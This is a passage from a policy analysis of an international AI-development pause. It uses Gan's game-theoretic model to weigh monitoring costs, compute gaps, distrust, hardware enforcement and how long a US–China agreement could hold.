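In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint (R), 3.2 from undetected cheating (T), 1.0 from an open race (P), and 0.6 from waiting while the other side advances (S). If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up with P.

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect continuing cheating, and w the window in months. Inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

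m ≥ ln[(T − P) / (R − P)] / w = 0.383 / w

At the start of the pause, w is 12 and m must be at least 0.032. The chance of catching a cheater in time is then only 32 per cent, but that is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is worth an average of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

Each country also has to pay for the monitoring. If a unit of m costs η, a country will join only if

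η × m ≤ R − P

Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but inspections would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of restraint after paying for it |
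|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be possible until month 31.8. By then so little of the pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, so the agreement could not begin. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would be possible only until month 10.9, instead of month 18.9.

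The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by 32 per cent. Applying that reduction to the example raises R from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and leaves more to spend on monitoring. Cooperation is then possible until month 25.5, so the leader has a selfish reason to help its rival with safety.

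### What a compute gap buys

If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement could never begin at Gan's assumed cost, but it could at half that cost. This comparison understates the effect of compute because the follower in the 4.4-month case learns nothing from the leader. It would catch up even sooner if it could also copy some of the leader's work.

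A less extreme case leads to the same conclusion. In the main example, the follower does as much of its own research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support. If that share rose to about 18 per cent and the follower relied less on diffusion, it would catch up in 7.6 months and the agreement could last only until month 2.5. In the Institute for Progress projection quoted earlier, China would have about 3 per cent of the American supply of computing power in 2026 without American chips, and more than 25 per cent with Nvidia's B30A. By this reasoning, the chip controls might decide whether a 36-month pause held for well over a year or failed within a few months. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly advises extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, while keeping cooperation with China possible.

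China would probably want more compute in return for a pause. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US–China agreement, the United States starts with about ten times as much compute as China but has less than twice as much by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. A concession that made the agreement acceptable to China would shorten the time the United States had to respond.

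Gan's simulations suggest that better security at American laboratories could make up for some of the time Washington loses by selling chips. In them, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. The two cuts are not equally difficult, so these figures don't rank them.

### Distrust and the cost of being inspected

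Like the stag hunt, Gan's model has a second stable outcome, in which both countries race. Monitoring strong enough to deter a lone cheater does not rule out that outcome. The model therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that governments would choose it. It also leaves out the distrust that export controls can create.

If each government puts the chance that the other will comply at only 0.8, each needs more monitoring before it will comply but is willing to pay for less. With Gan's other numbers, the agreement would last until about month 7, and it could not begin if that estimate fell below about 0.72. The invented estimates used earlier for China's belief in an American promise, 0.60 before the chip controls and 0.54 after them, are both too low for the agreement to begin, but both would be high enough if monitoring cost half as much.

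The calculation also omits the harm a government suffers when inspectors learn its secrets. Suppose this harm is 0.3 for each country. That leaves 1.2 of the 1.5 gained from cooperation to offset the burden of monitoring, so the countries need a window of 8.6 months, and the agreement ends around month 12. If the harm exceeded about 0.64, the agreement could not begin.

Exposing secrets may well be a bigger drawback of verification than the expense. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's designers expect the first verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. If the designers are right, making the devices reveal less would prolong an agreement more than making them cheaper.

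The compute gap therefore gives the leader more time to respond, but the controls that maintain it may convince the follower that the leader will not keep its word. Which effect is stronger depends on how much Chinese trust in the leader's promises has fallen, and nobody has measured that.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18.9-month figure depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, which assume a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries cooperate and 40 per cent if both race. Gan's simulation, which uses the AI Futures Project's figures, puts these risks at 2.3 and 80 per cent. With the simulation's risks, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race that would probably ruin both countries. A follower that understood this would cheat however good the monitoring was. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so the leader's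 threat to race becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

Gan also considers a milder scenario, in which racing carries a 28 per cent risk. Avoiding a race is then worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. For the agreement to hold, governments have to fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would refuse to restart one.

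The AI Futures Project offers its risk figures only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about them. The last possible date depends less on its estimate of how fast AI would improve. If full-speed progress from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts took 36 months instead of 18, that date would move only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

Gan assumes the follower would have 12 months to respond to a cheating leader at any point in the pause. But a leader could cheat faster as its compute grew. If a decisive advantage required as much progress as 12 months of full-speed work would bring at the start of the pause, cooperation would be possible only until month 12.4.

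It is also debatable whether being overtaken for a while would be decisive. In the simulation, a leader that never noticed the cheating and restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top experts, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower could use it, perhaps by attacking the leader's data centres.

The model is probably too pessimistic in assuming that a cheater could secretly run its entire normal programme, which would be difficult with inspectors in the main data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That time would be shorter if a million chips, about 5 per cent of the world's stock, were untraced, as Koopmanschap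 and Barten estimate.

### What growing compute does to a pause

The last date at which cooperation is possible is especially sensitive to how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would be possible only until month 10.9. In Plan A, however, compute doubles only every one to three years after 2034. Roughly rescaling Gan's equation to a doubling time of 18 months extends the limit to about four years. That is almost enough for Plan A's five-year pause, because the scheduled restart would protect roughly the last six months.

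Slower growth in compute doesn't remove the danger from the compute already accumulated. Forethought, a research group, calculates that total compute in Plan A rises about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes AI improve itself about five times faster, a race that began in 2040 would run some 600 times as fast as one that began in 2030, so a process that would have taken a year could finish within a day.

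Forethought suggests limiting new chips and chip factories first, and letting capability grow slowly through better software. In Gan's model, the window would then stop shrinking. But better software leaks more easily to secret projects, and Forethought thinks improving AI by adding compute is probably safer. A cap on chips could also leave China permanently behind, which Beijing would call containment.

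### Verification compared with automatic enforcement

An agreement could instead rely on chips that refuse forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare this approach with one that only detects violations. They consider an agreement stable if

W × (1 − d) × q < 1

W is the value of winning a race relative to keeping the agreement, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first country to cheat wins. If W is 1.5 and d is 0.1, the agreement holds as long as q is below 0.74. If W is 2, with the same d, it holds only if q is below 0.56. The formula gives losing the race the same value as a catastrophe, which probably makes agreements look more stable than they would be.

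With verification alone, a government that discovers cheating can use all its own chips at once, which keeps q close to one half. But the agreement may then collapse suddenly, with both countries using a large stock of unrestricted chips for the work they had banned.

Automatic enforcement prevents such a sudden exit because neither government alone can change the rules on its chips. But if one government finds a way around the restrictions, the country that complied is still restricted and has to unlock its own chips before it can respond. In Gan's model, this delays that country's restart, and a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months.

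Aarne and Petrie expect verification alone to be more stable in most cases. They make an exception for cases where a cheater could win within hours, before anyone could respond. They thought this implausible in 2025, but Forethought's estimate for 2040 makes such a quick win easier to imagine. Automatic rules may therefore become more useful late in a long pause, when a collapse would be most dangerous, though cheaters would also have had longer to look for flaws in them.

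Plan A instead relies on each country threatening to destroy the other's data centres if it cheats. Each puts its data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because its rival would then destroy its data centres too. A cheater might also have copied its best models elsewhere before the attack.

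### When a pause should end

Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. Governments could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

On Gan's main figures, a first period of about two years could work. Monitoring would be worth its cost until month 18.9, and a follower that started cheating after that could not catch up before the pause ended. A much longer period would need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute. But if the end date is known, each government can prepare to race on the day the pause ends, using all the chips it has installed in the meantime.
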